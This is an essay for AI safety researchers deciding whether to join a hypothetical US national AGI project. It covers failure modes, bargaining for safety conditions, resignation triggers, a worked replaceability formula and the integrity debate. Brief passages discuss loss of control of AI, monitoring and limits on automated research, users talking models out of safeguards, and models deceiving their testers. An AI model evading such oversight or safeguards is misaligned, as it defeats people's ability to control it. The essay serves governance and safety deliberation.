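Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list seven ways an American national project could fail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and think such a project would be too dangerous to attempt. They want countries to build the means to halt frontier AI everywhere, and then to halt it. They expect a national project to carry as high a risk of losing control of AI as today's lightly regulated companies do. They also expect it to lower the risk that terrorists misuse AI, but raise the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule.

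| How the project could fail | Conditions that would help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| China overtakes the United States | An independent intelligence office | Pauses would still use up some of the lead |
| Terrorists or rogue states get dangerous capabilities | Reporting triggers, and a plan for stolen models | Most of the protection would depend on security staff |
| War, or sabotage that could lead to it | Ways to verify an agreement, and crisis plans | Rivals might not believe American assurances |
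| Better chips or methods turn out to be necessary | None | Safety researchers would get more time |
| People lose control of the AI | The board, staff pauses, reporting, risk monitoring and limits on automated research | Nobody may know how to align it in time |
| Superintelligence gives no decisive advantage | None | The project would have taken its risks for nothing |
| Someone uses the AI to seize power, or leaders dare not use it for fear of this | The dissent channel, and a plan for a coup | The board would have no say over the government's use of AI |

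Most of the conditions address loss of control. They would do much less to prevent a seizure of power, which Hastings-Woodhouse leaves outside the scope of her proposals. A researcher worried about a coup should also ask for protections such as AI trained to refuse illegal orders and a law requiring the project to share its models with several companies.

Barnett and Scher suggest that aiming for one particular military capability might be safer than building superintelligence and then looking for a use for it, because the AI might not need to be as capable. A recruit could ask what the project is trying to obtain and whether it would stop once it succeeded. Barnett and Scher also ask how the project would recognise that its strategy was too dangerous. One sign might be that developers can't prevent users from talking a model out of its safeguards, since they would then probably also fail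 to give it more complicated values. The recruit should ask for a written list of such signs, because leaders who have staked their careers on the project will find it hard to recognise bad news later.

Hastings-Woodhouse writes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that kept to all these conditions would probably have to pause. The recruiter's reaction to the prospect of a pause may be the most useful thing the researcher learns. If the schedule has no room for a long one, the project's leaders probably don't expect the board to refuse them anything.

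### Why a promise may not last

Officials may accept researchers' conditions sincerely and abandon them later. OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the chips it had promised, even though rivals were eager to hire those researchers. A government project that had absorbed those rivals would have less to lose by breaking its promises. The official who made the promise might also leave after the next election.

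One recruit has little power to demand better conditions. Suppose 60 qualified people apply for 40 safety posts. If 20 of them refused, the project could still fill every post, though with weaker staff. If 30 refused, a quarter of the posts would be empty. A group of applicants could therefore get conditions that none of them could get alone, but only if it included well over a third of all applicants. The physicists who boycotted the Strategic Defense Initiative had a harder task, because about 2,700 applicants would have had to withdraw before its office ran short of proposals to fund.

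A group of researchers would do best to bargain before the project exists. Its members still have other jobs then, Congress hasn't written the law, and the project's supporters want respected researchers' backing to help persuade doubtful senators. If the Super Intelligence Force's report recommended a project, researchers would probably have some months to agree on what they wanted.

In early 1943, the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher set conditions for joining Los Alamos. General Groves planned to run it as an Army laboratory, with the scientists as officers. Rabi and Bacher, whom Oppenheimer badly wanted, told Oppenheimer that they and many others wouldn't work on those terms. Groves gave way, on the understanding that the scientists might have to become officers later, which never happened. Bacher went to Los Alamos, but his letter of acceptance was also his resignation, effective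 the day the laboratory became military. Rabi served only as an adviser. Their demand concerned working conditions and didn't delay the bomb. Groves would surely have resisted a demand for a say in how the Army used it.

Once the project depends on its staff, the government can treat their joint refusal to work as a threat to the country, so waiting until then to set conditions may not put them in a stronger position. American air traffic depended on the controllers who went on strike in August 1981, but federal employees may not strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of the controllers within days. Staff of a private contractor would have more freedom to act together. Independent consultants might have less, since in 1990 the Supreme Court held that a group of Washington lawyers had broken competition law by jointly refusing court-appointed work until their fees rose. A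 group that asked for safety rules instead of money would have a better case, but it should still consult a lawyer.

### Making the conditions binding

Conditions are hardest to break when they are written into law. The simplest such law would forbid the project to spend money on any training run the board hadn't approved. Congress has used a similar spending ban since 2011 to stop NASA from working directly with the Chinese government or Chinese companies unless the agency meets strict conditions, and NASA has complied even though many scientists dislike the ban. Congress has to renew that ban every year, so an AGI project's rule would be better placed in its founding law. The law could also require the board to report any unapproved run to the congressional intelligence committees within a few days, so that Congress would learn of a breach.

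The researcher's own contract can protect her even if Congress does nothing. Company executives often have a clause that lets them resign for "good reason", such as a cut in their powers, and still collect severance pay. A contractor could offer its safety staff a similar clause that counts an unapproved training run or the closure of the dissent channel as good reason. The clause wouldn't make the project keep its rules, but it would make it easier for her to leave if the project broke them.

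Conditions stated in public carry some weight even when no court will enforce them. In 1973, senators confirmed Elliot Richardson as attorney general after he promised to protect the independence of the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. That October, President Nixon ordered him to dismiss the prosecutor, Archibald Cox. Richardson resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third in line dismissed Cox. The promise didn't save Cox's job, but because it was public, Richardson's resignation needed little explanation, and public anger was so great that a new special prosecutor was at work within weeks. Nixon resigned the following August.

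Before signing a secrecy agreement, a researcher could publish a list of events that would make her resign. If she later left without explanation, outsiders would have some idea why. The list should be fairly long and general. If it contained only one event, her departure would reveal that this event had happened, and officials might call that a disclosure of secrets. With six events on the list, outsiders would learn only that something serious had gone wrong. She would also have to promise to say so if she left for another reason, such as illness, or her departure might cause false alarm.

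### Why people stay too long

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how leaving an organization and complaining to it affect each other. He had wondered why Nigeria's railways stayed so bad despite competition from trucks. He concluded that the customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain. Its managers could tolerate the lost fares because the government covered the deficit. An AGI project funded by Congress might lose its most worried researchers in the same way and be little affected by their leaving.

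But Hirschman also thought that managers take complaints more seriously when they come from someone who might leave. A researcher's threat to leave works best if she prefers to stay, because people who quit at the first disappointment never argue. Managers must believe that she would go and that losing her would hurt. She can make her willingness to go more credible by keeping enough savings for a year, or by asking METR or a university whether it would take her back. Managers would be much harder to convince if she had sold her house and had no other possible employer in her field.

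Hirschman gave several reasons why people stay in organisations they should leave. People who gave up a lot to join an organisation are slow to admit that it is getting worse. A researcher who had waited eight months for a clearance and moved her family to a secure site would have made that kind of sacrifice. Loyalty also keeps people from leaving, and it is probably strong in a small group that believes it is protecting the world.

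Leaving is especially hard when an organisation does harm that its former members can't escape. Someone who gives up on a bad railway can stop riding its trains, but a researcher who left a reckless AGI project would still be exposed to the risks from its AI. The worse the project became, the more she would feel she had to stay to prevent something even worse. She might be right, but she would feel this whether or not she was preventing anything, so she should keep a record of each serious objection she makes and what changed because of it. If nothing has changed after a year, she has much less reason to think that her presence is restraining the project.

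Managers can also make a dissenter harmless by welcoming her. Hirschman drew on an account by James Thomson, a former official, of how the Johnson administration handled doubts about the Vietnam War. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against escalation so regularly that it became his role. His colleagues could feel they had heard the other side, and they always knew what he would say. Hirschman thought someone who accepts this role gives up the strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest. Ball left in 1966 without a public protest, and the war continued. The director of an AGI project might likewise welcome a pessimist who had given up the threat to resign.

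### Writing the resignation in advance

Feynman joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. In a 1981 television interview, he said that he never reconsidered after Germany surrendered, and that it was immoral of him to have forgotten why he was there. Joseph Rotblat had kept his reason for joining in mind, and he left the project. A researcher can make it easier to reconsider by writing down, before her first day, why she is joining and what would make her resign. The list should include the loss of her main reason for joining, for example through a verified agreement with China to stop.

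The events should be things that she could observe from her own job, since she might never hear about a decision in another compartment. "The project stops taking safety seriously" is too vague, because she could always find a reason to think that it hadn't happened yet. These would be clearer:

- The project starts a training run after the board has refused it or without asking.
- A manager orders her to change a test result or leave one out of a report.
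- Someone who stopped a run or used the dissent channel loses a clearance within six months, without a convincing explanation.
- Leaders lift the limit on automated research without a vote of the board.
- The time available for testing a new model falls below half of what it was when she joined.

The last of these compares the present with the day she joined, because small changes add up. If the project cut testing time by 15% five times, each cut might look tolerable, but together they would remove more than half of the original time (0.85⁵ is about 0.44).

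She should give the list to a colleague she trusts, preferably one with the same clearances so that they can lawfully discuss the evidence. They could review it together every few months. The colleague's main role is to disagree when she explains why an event on the list doesn't really count. Some flexibility is sensible, since a fixed rule might force her out just as she was about to win an important argument. They might agree that she will resign if one of the events happens unless the colleague, having heard her reasons, thinks she should stay. If they are on the same team, both may have grown used to the place, so an outside friend should have a copy of whatever she can share.

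The law would rarely stop her from resigning. The American constitution forbids forced labour, though she might have to give notice or repay a bonus. The exception would be a researcher in uniform, because the armed forces can refuse or delay an officer's resignation, which is one reason to follow Bacher's example. The Army Reserve revived the idea of putting technologists in uniform in June 2025, when it made four technology executives lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's chief product officer.

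Speaking after leaving would be harder. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take everything he earned from it, although the government didn't claim in the case that the book contained any secrets. The researcher should have a lawyer read the secrecy agreement before she signs it. She should also ask which facts she could mention after leaving, such as how many times the board refused a run or whether the project ever paused. It would be sensible to submit a short farewell statement for review while she is still on good terms with everyone.

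A researcher could also ask for a rule that when a senior safety researcher resigns, the project must tell the congressional intelligence committees and let them interview her in private. Before their next vote on the project's budget, the committees could then hear the classified evidence that she couldn't give to journalists.

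## Working the decision through with numbers

Once a researcher knows what conditions the project would accept, she can compare the good she might do there with what her move would cost. A short formula shows how the considerations fit together:

net effect = *p*(1 − *r*)*G* − *L* − (1 − *q*)*O*.

- *G* is the good she would do if the project's leaders acted on her safety advice. It sets the scale, so call it 100 and measure everything else against it.
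- *p* is the chance that they would act on it.
- *r* is the chance that someone equally good would take the post if she refused.
- *L* is the cost of legitimation, the harm done by trust that her name brings to a project that doesn't deserve it.
- *O* is the value of the work she would otherwise do over the same years.
- *q* is the chance that other people would cover that work after she left.

Joining helps only if the leaders listen to her and nobody else would have given them the same advice, so the first term multiplies *G* by the probability of each. She also gives up her present work, but the world loses it only if nobody else does it.

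Say Maya is a senior independent evaluator and Tom does safety research at a frontier company. Both get an offer. All the numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. For both, *L* is 2, *p* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.5, so the first term is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100, or 10. Maya's present work is worth 20, and there is a 30% chance that others would cover it. Tom's is worth 6, because his company has many other safety staff, and there is a 60% chance that they would cover it.

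Maya's net effect is 10 − 2 − 0.7 × 20 = −6, and Tom's is 10 − 2 − 0.4 × 6 = +5.6. Joining is therefore worthwhile for Tom but not for Maya, even though the project and its leaders are the same.

In practice, a replacement is usually somewhat worse at the job. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) imagines a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week, when the person who would have taken her job could save nine. In the formula, this gives an *r* of 0.9. An *r* of 0.5 could therefore also mean that the project would certainly fill the post, but with someone half as good.

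Researchers can easily overestimate *r*. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warns that people need a detailed analysis before concluding that a job would have little impact because someone else would do it. It suggests asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you. A recruiter may flatter Maya, but "we would leave the post empty for a year" would suggest a much lower *r* than "we have three other finalists."

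### Which number decides the answer

The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reverse each person's answer.

| Input | Value used | Maya should join if it is | Tom should refuse if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, leaders act on advice | 0.2 | above 0.32 | below about 0.09 |
| *r*, an equal takes the post | 0.5 | below 0.2 | above 0.78 |
| *G*, good done if heeded | 100 | above 160 | below 44 |
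| *L*, legitimation cost | 2 | (no value is low enough) | above 7.6 |
| *O*, value of present work | 20 for Maya, 6 for Tom | below about 11 | above 20 |
| *q*, others cover that work | 0.3 for Maya, 0.6 for Tom | above 0.6 | (no value is low enough) |

Maya's total would still be −4 even if her name gave the project no legitimacy, so that concern can't settle her decision. Tom's total would still be +2 if nobody covered his work.

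The most important input is *p*, because reasonable people could put it on either side of both break-even points. Someone impressed by OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra might say 0.4, which gives Maya +4 and Tom +15.6. Someone who thinks Truman's response to his advisers on the hydrogen bomb is the better guide might say 0.05, which gives Maya −13.5 and Tom −1.9. If *p* is between 0.09 and 0.32, Tom should go and Maya should stay.

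A researcher can easily set *p* too high by counting every piece of advice that managers accept, since they are more likely to accept advice that is easy to follow. Suppose the leaders would act on 60% of the easy advice, which is worth 10 in total, but are only 10% likely to act on the hard advice, which is worth 90. The expected good is then 6 + 9, or 15, rather than the 20 that a *p* of 0.2 gives. Tom's net effect falls to +3.1 and Maya's to −8.5. The hard advice is mostly advice to wait, so the researcher should think hardest about how the leaders would respond to that.

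The researcher can also change *p* by bargaining before she joins, and bargaining affects no other input as directly. If a board with the power to stop training runs raised *p* from 0.2 to 0.35, Maya's net effect would go from −6 to +1.5.

For Maya, *O* could matter almost as much. If a closed project left her with only older models to test, her work might be worth 8 instead of 20, and the value of joining would be +2.4.

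The formula also leaves out the vacancy that a replacement creates at his old employer. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012), a thesis on career choice, includes it. Suppose the equal who would take the job if Maya refused works for another independent evaluator, where his work is also worth 20 and there is a 30% chance that someone else would cover it. By joining, Maya would prevent an expected loss of 0.5 × 14, or 7, at that evaluator, which raises her total from −6 to +1. If he would come from a company like Tom's, she would prevent a loss of only 1.2, and her total would still be −4.8. So before she turns down the job to protect independent institutions, she should find out who else is on the shortlist.

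### When many people choose at once

A project that approaches Maya will also approach people like her, and they may all reason the same way. If they do, their choices will change the inputs each of them used.

Suppose ten company researchers with Tom's numbers apply for one post. Each thinks the others are as good as he is, so he sets *r* at 0.9. The first term falls to 2, the net effect falls to −2.4, and he withdraws. But the other nine withdraw for the same reason, and the post goes to someone much weaker. If none of the remaining applicants could do the job, *r* was really 0, and any one of the ten would have had a net effect of +15.6 by taking the post.

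The opposite mistake can empty an institution. Suppose five evaluators at one non-profit each believe there is a 70% chance that the others would cover their work (*q* = 0.7). Each calculates 10 − 2 − 0.3 × 20 = +2 and joins. But if all five leave, nobody is left to cover the work, so *q* is 0 and the value of each departure is 10 − 2 − 20 = −12.

They could avoid both mistakes by treating the decision as one for the whole group. If the senior evaluators all joined or all refused, few equally skilled people would be left to take their posts, so *r* might fall to 0.1. Joining together would be a much stronger endorsement, so *L* might rise from 2 to 6 per person. The work each one gave up would also be worth more on average, because the last evaluator to leave would be harder to do without than the first, so Maya's *O* might rise from 20 to 30 and Tom's from 6 to 9. Maya's share of the group's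 net effect would then be 18 − 6 − 21 = −9, and Tom's would be 18 − 6 − 3.6 = +8.4.

The break-even value of *p* hardly moves, from 0.32 to 0.30 for Maya and from 0.09 to about 0.11 for Tom, because the changes mostly cancel out. But a group might also have a higher *p*. A commenter on Ellen's essay *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argued that the beliefs of people in an organisation tend to converge, so if some of them keep arguing persuasively that the technology could kill everyone, the whole organisation will take the danger more seriously. If twenty evaluators could raise *p* to 0.35 where one couldn't, Maya's share would be +4.5, and she would have reason to join only if the others did.

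The same commenter thought that engineers who build the models might be more persuasive than safety staff, because managers can easily dismiss an "AI safety person" who talks about disaster. Taking an engineering job might therefore be another way for Tom to raise *p*, though he would also be speeding up the project.

### The most optimistic candidate

Even careful, well-meaning people will estimate the net effect of joining differently, and those with the highest estimates will be the ones who join. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people can each take an action that affects everybody. If each person acts whenever her own estimate of the action's value is positive, harmful actions happen too often, because one person's overestimate is enough.

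In their model, the action has a true value *V*. Each of *N* people sees *V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent. If *F* is the probability distribution of the errors, the chance that one person wrongly thinks a harmful action is good is 1 − *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one of the *N* does so is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose the true net effect of Maya joining is −6, and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6. A single evaluator then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that she should join. The chance that at least one evaluator makes this mistake is about 50% with four evaluators and 97% with twenty.

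However, the curse is this strong only if one person can cause the harm alone. One evaluator who joins by mistake does 6 units of harm and doesn't commit the others. A larger harm, such as a careless project winning funding because respected researchers have signed up, would probably require several of them to join by mistake. If it took five of the twenty evaluators, the chance would be about 20%, and if it took ten, it would be less than 0.1%. The curse is therefore most serious for an act that one person can take alone, such as giving the project its first famous endorsement before Congress has voted.

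The best remedy is for the candidates to share their estimates. If Maya and three colleagues averaged four independent estimates, the typical error would fall from 6 to 3, and they would have about a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that joining was good. The improvement would be smaller if they had all read the same newspaper stories and made the same mistakes.

If they can't talk, perhaps because the offers are secret, each can require a wider margin. In one version of the model, where the true value is as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues find that four people should each act only if their estimate is at least one typical error above zero. That would be +6 in Maya's units, so Tom's +5.6 would fall just short, though he needs the margin only if his joining would also commit his colleagues.

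A third remedy is to hold a vote, or imagine how one would go, and follow the majority. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to take an action may leave out people who never acquired the means because they thought it was a bad idea. A poll of researchers who had applied for security clearances would have this problem, since many of those who most distrust the project wouldn't have applied.

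The curse also applies when one person can block something good. If only three people in the country could run a certain test and the project needed all of them, the most pessimistic of the three would decide for everyone. A researcher in that position should be slower to refuse than her own estimate suggests.

The paper's real examples include a decision by Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later left Los Alamos. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues about his idea. Bostrom and his co-authors say this triggered Britain's bomb project. That seems too strong, given how much Frisch and Peierls's calculation contributed. But Rotblat did act on his own guess about Germany, and he later came to think he had overestimated the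 threat.

The main objection to their advice is that it would also have stopped some admirable people. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites their admission that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. They suggest that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that a wider vote, including the public, might have backed Ellsberg. Maya can treat the curse as a reason to check her estimate with others and still make the decision herself.

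### When the help itself does harm

Multiplying *G* by *p* assumes that Maya's work has no effect if the leaders ignore her advice. But they could ignore her warnings and still use her methods, since a technique that made models follow instructions reliably would also be useful to people who don't intend to slow down.

Ellen argued that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn those models into products, and that research into dangerous capabilities can give other people ideas for building them. An AGI project might use the same methods to train its next model sooner, or officials who had been holding back might go ahead.

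To allow for this, we can subtract another term, *u*(1 − *r*)*H*, where *u* is the chance that the leaders use the researcher's work to go faster and *H* is the harm if they do. Leaders accept useful tools more easily than advice to wait, so *u* may be much higher than *p*. If *u* is 0.8 and *H* is 10, Tom loses another 4 and is left with +1.6. If *H* is 14, his net effect is zero. The harm from going faster would therefore cancel Tom's positive effect even if it were only about a seventh as large as the good he would do if the leaders listened.

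If the project is reckless enough, *G* could be negative, because following good technical advice would help it build something uncontrollable sooner. Joining would then be wrong at any value of *p*, and more influence would do more harm.

The researcher can reduce *H* through her choice of work. Measuring whether a model is deceiving its testers contributes less to what the leaders can build than making the model more obedient does, though good measurements also help engineers. Interpretability is harder to classify because it might be the only way to catch a dangerous model, but it might also show how to make a better one.

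### If her influence doesn't last

A researcher who joins in 2027 may have influence only until AI does most of the research. If *G* assumes five years of influence, worth 20 a year, and AI takes over after two, *G* falls to 40 and the first term falls to 4. If Tom's present work kept its full value, his net effect would be −0.4. But AI would probably take over much of that work too. If *O* fell in the same proportion, to 2.4, his net effect would be about +1, and Maya's, with an *O* of 8, would be −3.6.

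The legitimation cost doesn't shrink in this way, since most of it would come when Congress first voted to fund the project.

The important decisions might also come early. If 80 of the 100 points depended on what happened in the first two years, such as the choice of training methods and the rules for using AI as a researcher, Tom would still score +3.6 with his present work counted at full value. Delay would then greatly reduce the value of joining. Someone who accepted a job in January 2027 and waited eight months for a clearance would start in September, six months before the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

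### George the chemist

Some philosophers would say that Maya is making a mistake by doing this sum at all, however good her numbers are. Bernard Williams made the best-known case for this in 1973. His "A Critique of Utilitarianism" describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says no because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

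The formula clearly favors George taking the job. He has no job to give up, so *O* is zero, and the research would go more slowly with him than with the man who would otherwise be hired. Utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, also implies that he should obviously take the job.

Williams didn't claim that this was certainly the wrong answer. In a companion case, a captain will shoot twenty prisoners unless a visitor called Jim shoots one of them himself, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* explains that he objected to how utilitarians reach their answers. They treat what George does and what another chemist would do in his place as the same kind of thing, outcomes that George can affect. Williams thought each of us is specially responsible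 for what we do ourselves. People also have commitments that shape their lives, and he thought it absurd to expect George to set his aside whenever other people's plans change which choice gives the best total. He called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning his wholeness as a person who acts from his own convictions.

Williams had already rejected the natural response of including in the formula the distress a researcher would feel at acting against her conscience. He thought that once someone is willing to look at his deepest commitment as one more item to weigh, "the argument in any serious case is over anyway." Utilitarians also can't consistently give the distress much weight. If taking the job is right by their standard, George has no good reason to feel guilty about it, and they can call his refusal squeamish.

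Williams thought that George's decision was too private to set an example. A well-known safety researcher's decision could be very public, and many others might follow it, so the formula includes a downside for Maya that it doesn't include for George. Williams's objection still applies, though, because a larger *L* would still be part of a sum.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have several replies. MacAskill accepts for the sake of argument that George has a strong reason to refuse, but says such reasons disappear if the commitment rests on a mistake. Suppose Maya refuses to work on AGI because she wants to protect people from it. If joining would protect them better, her dislike of the project conflicts with the concern that produced it, and integrity requires her to rethink the dislike. MacAskill's example is Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm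 but did it to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than quitting would have.

MacAskill also discusses Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have. This example is harder to apply to AGI because a safety researcher who did her job well would make the project's product more useful. Schindler's justification would apply to her only if she also made the project slower or more careful.

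Peter Railton gives a different reply in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He admits that constantly living by a moral theory can estrange people from their own commitments, but argues that consequentialism needn't defeat itself in this way. Someone can judge her life by its results without calculating before every choice. She might do more good overall by being a person who won't build certain things, especially if she would otherwise be calculating inside a secret project with colleagues who wanted her to stay. On this view, George's refusal could come from a character that a consequentialist has reason to want people to have. Williams thought this reply was incoherent, because George can't sincerely hold the commitment while regarding it as a device for producing good results.

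MacAskill separates integrity itself from the practical effects of compromising it. People who hate what they are doing may burn out, and people who spend years among colleagues with different values may come to share them. Both would reduce the good Maya could do, so they belong in the formula even if Williams is right that integrity itself doesn't. For someone considering a lucrative career, MacAskill suggests trying it for a year or two, since going back is easy. Maya would give up more by trying an AGI project, because a year there might use up half of her useful time and make her name part of the project's record.

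Williams gives Maya no procedure to replace the sum. He wanted people to ask themselves what they thought of the case and what place integrity had in their thinking. But she can find out which kind of commitment she has by imagining she knew for certain that the net effect of joining was +50. If she would then join, her objection was about the consequences, and she should go back to estimating *p*. If she would still refuse, she objects to building AGI itself, as George objected to chemical weapons, and she can use the formula at most to estimate how much worse off her refusal might leave other people.
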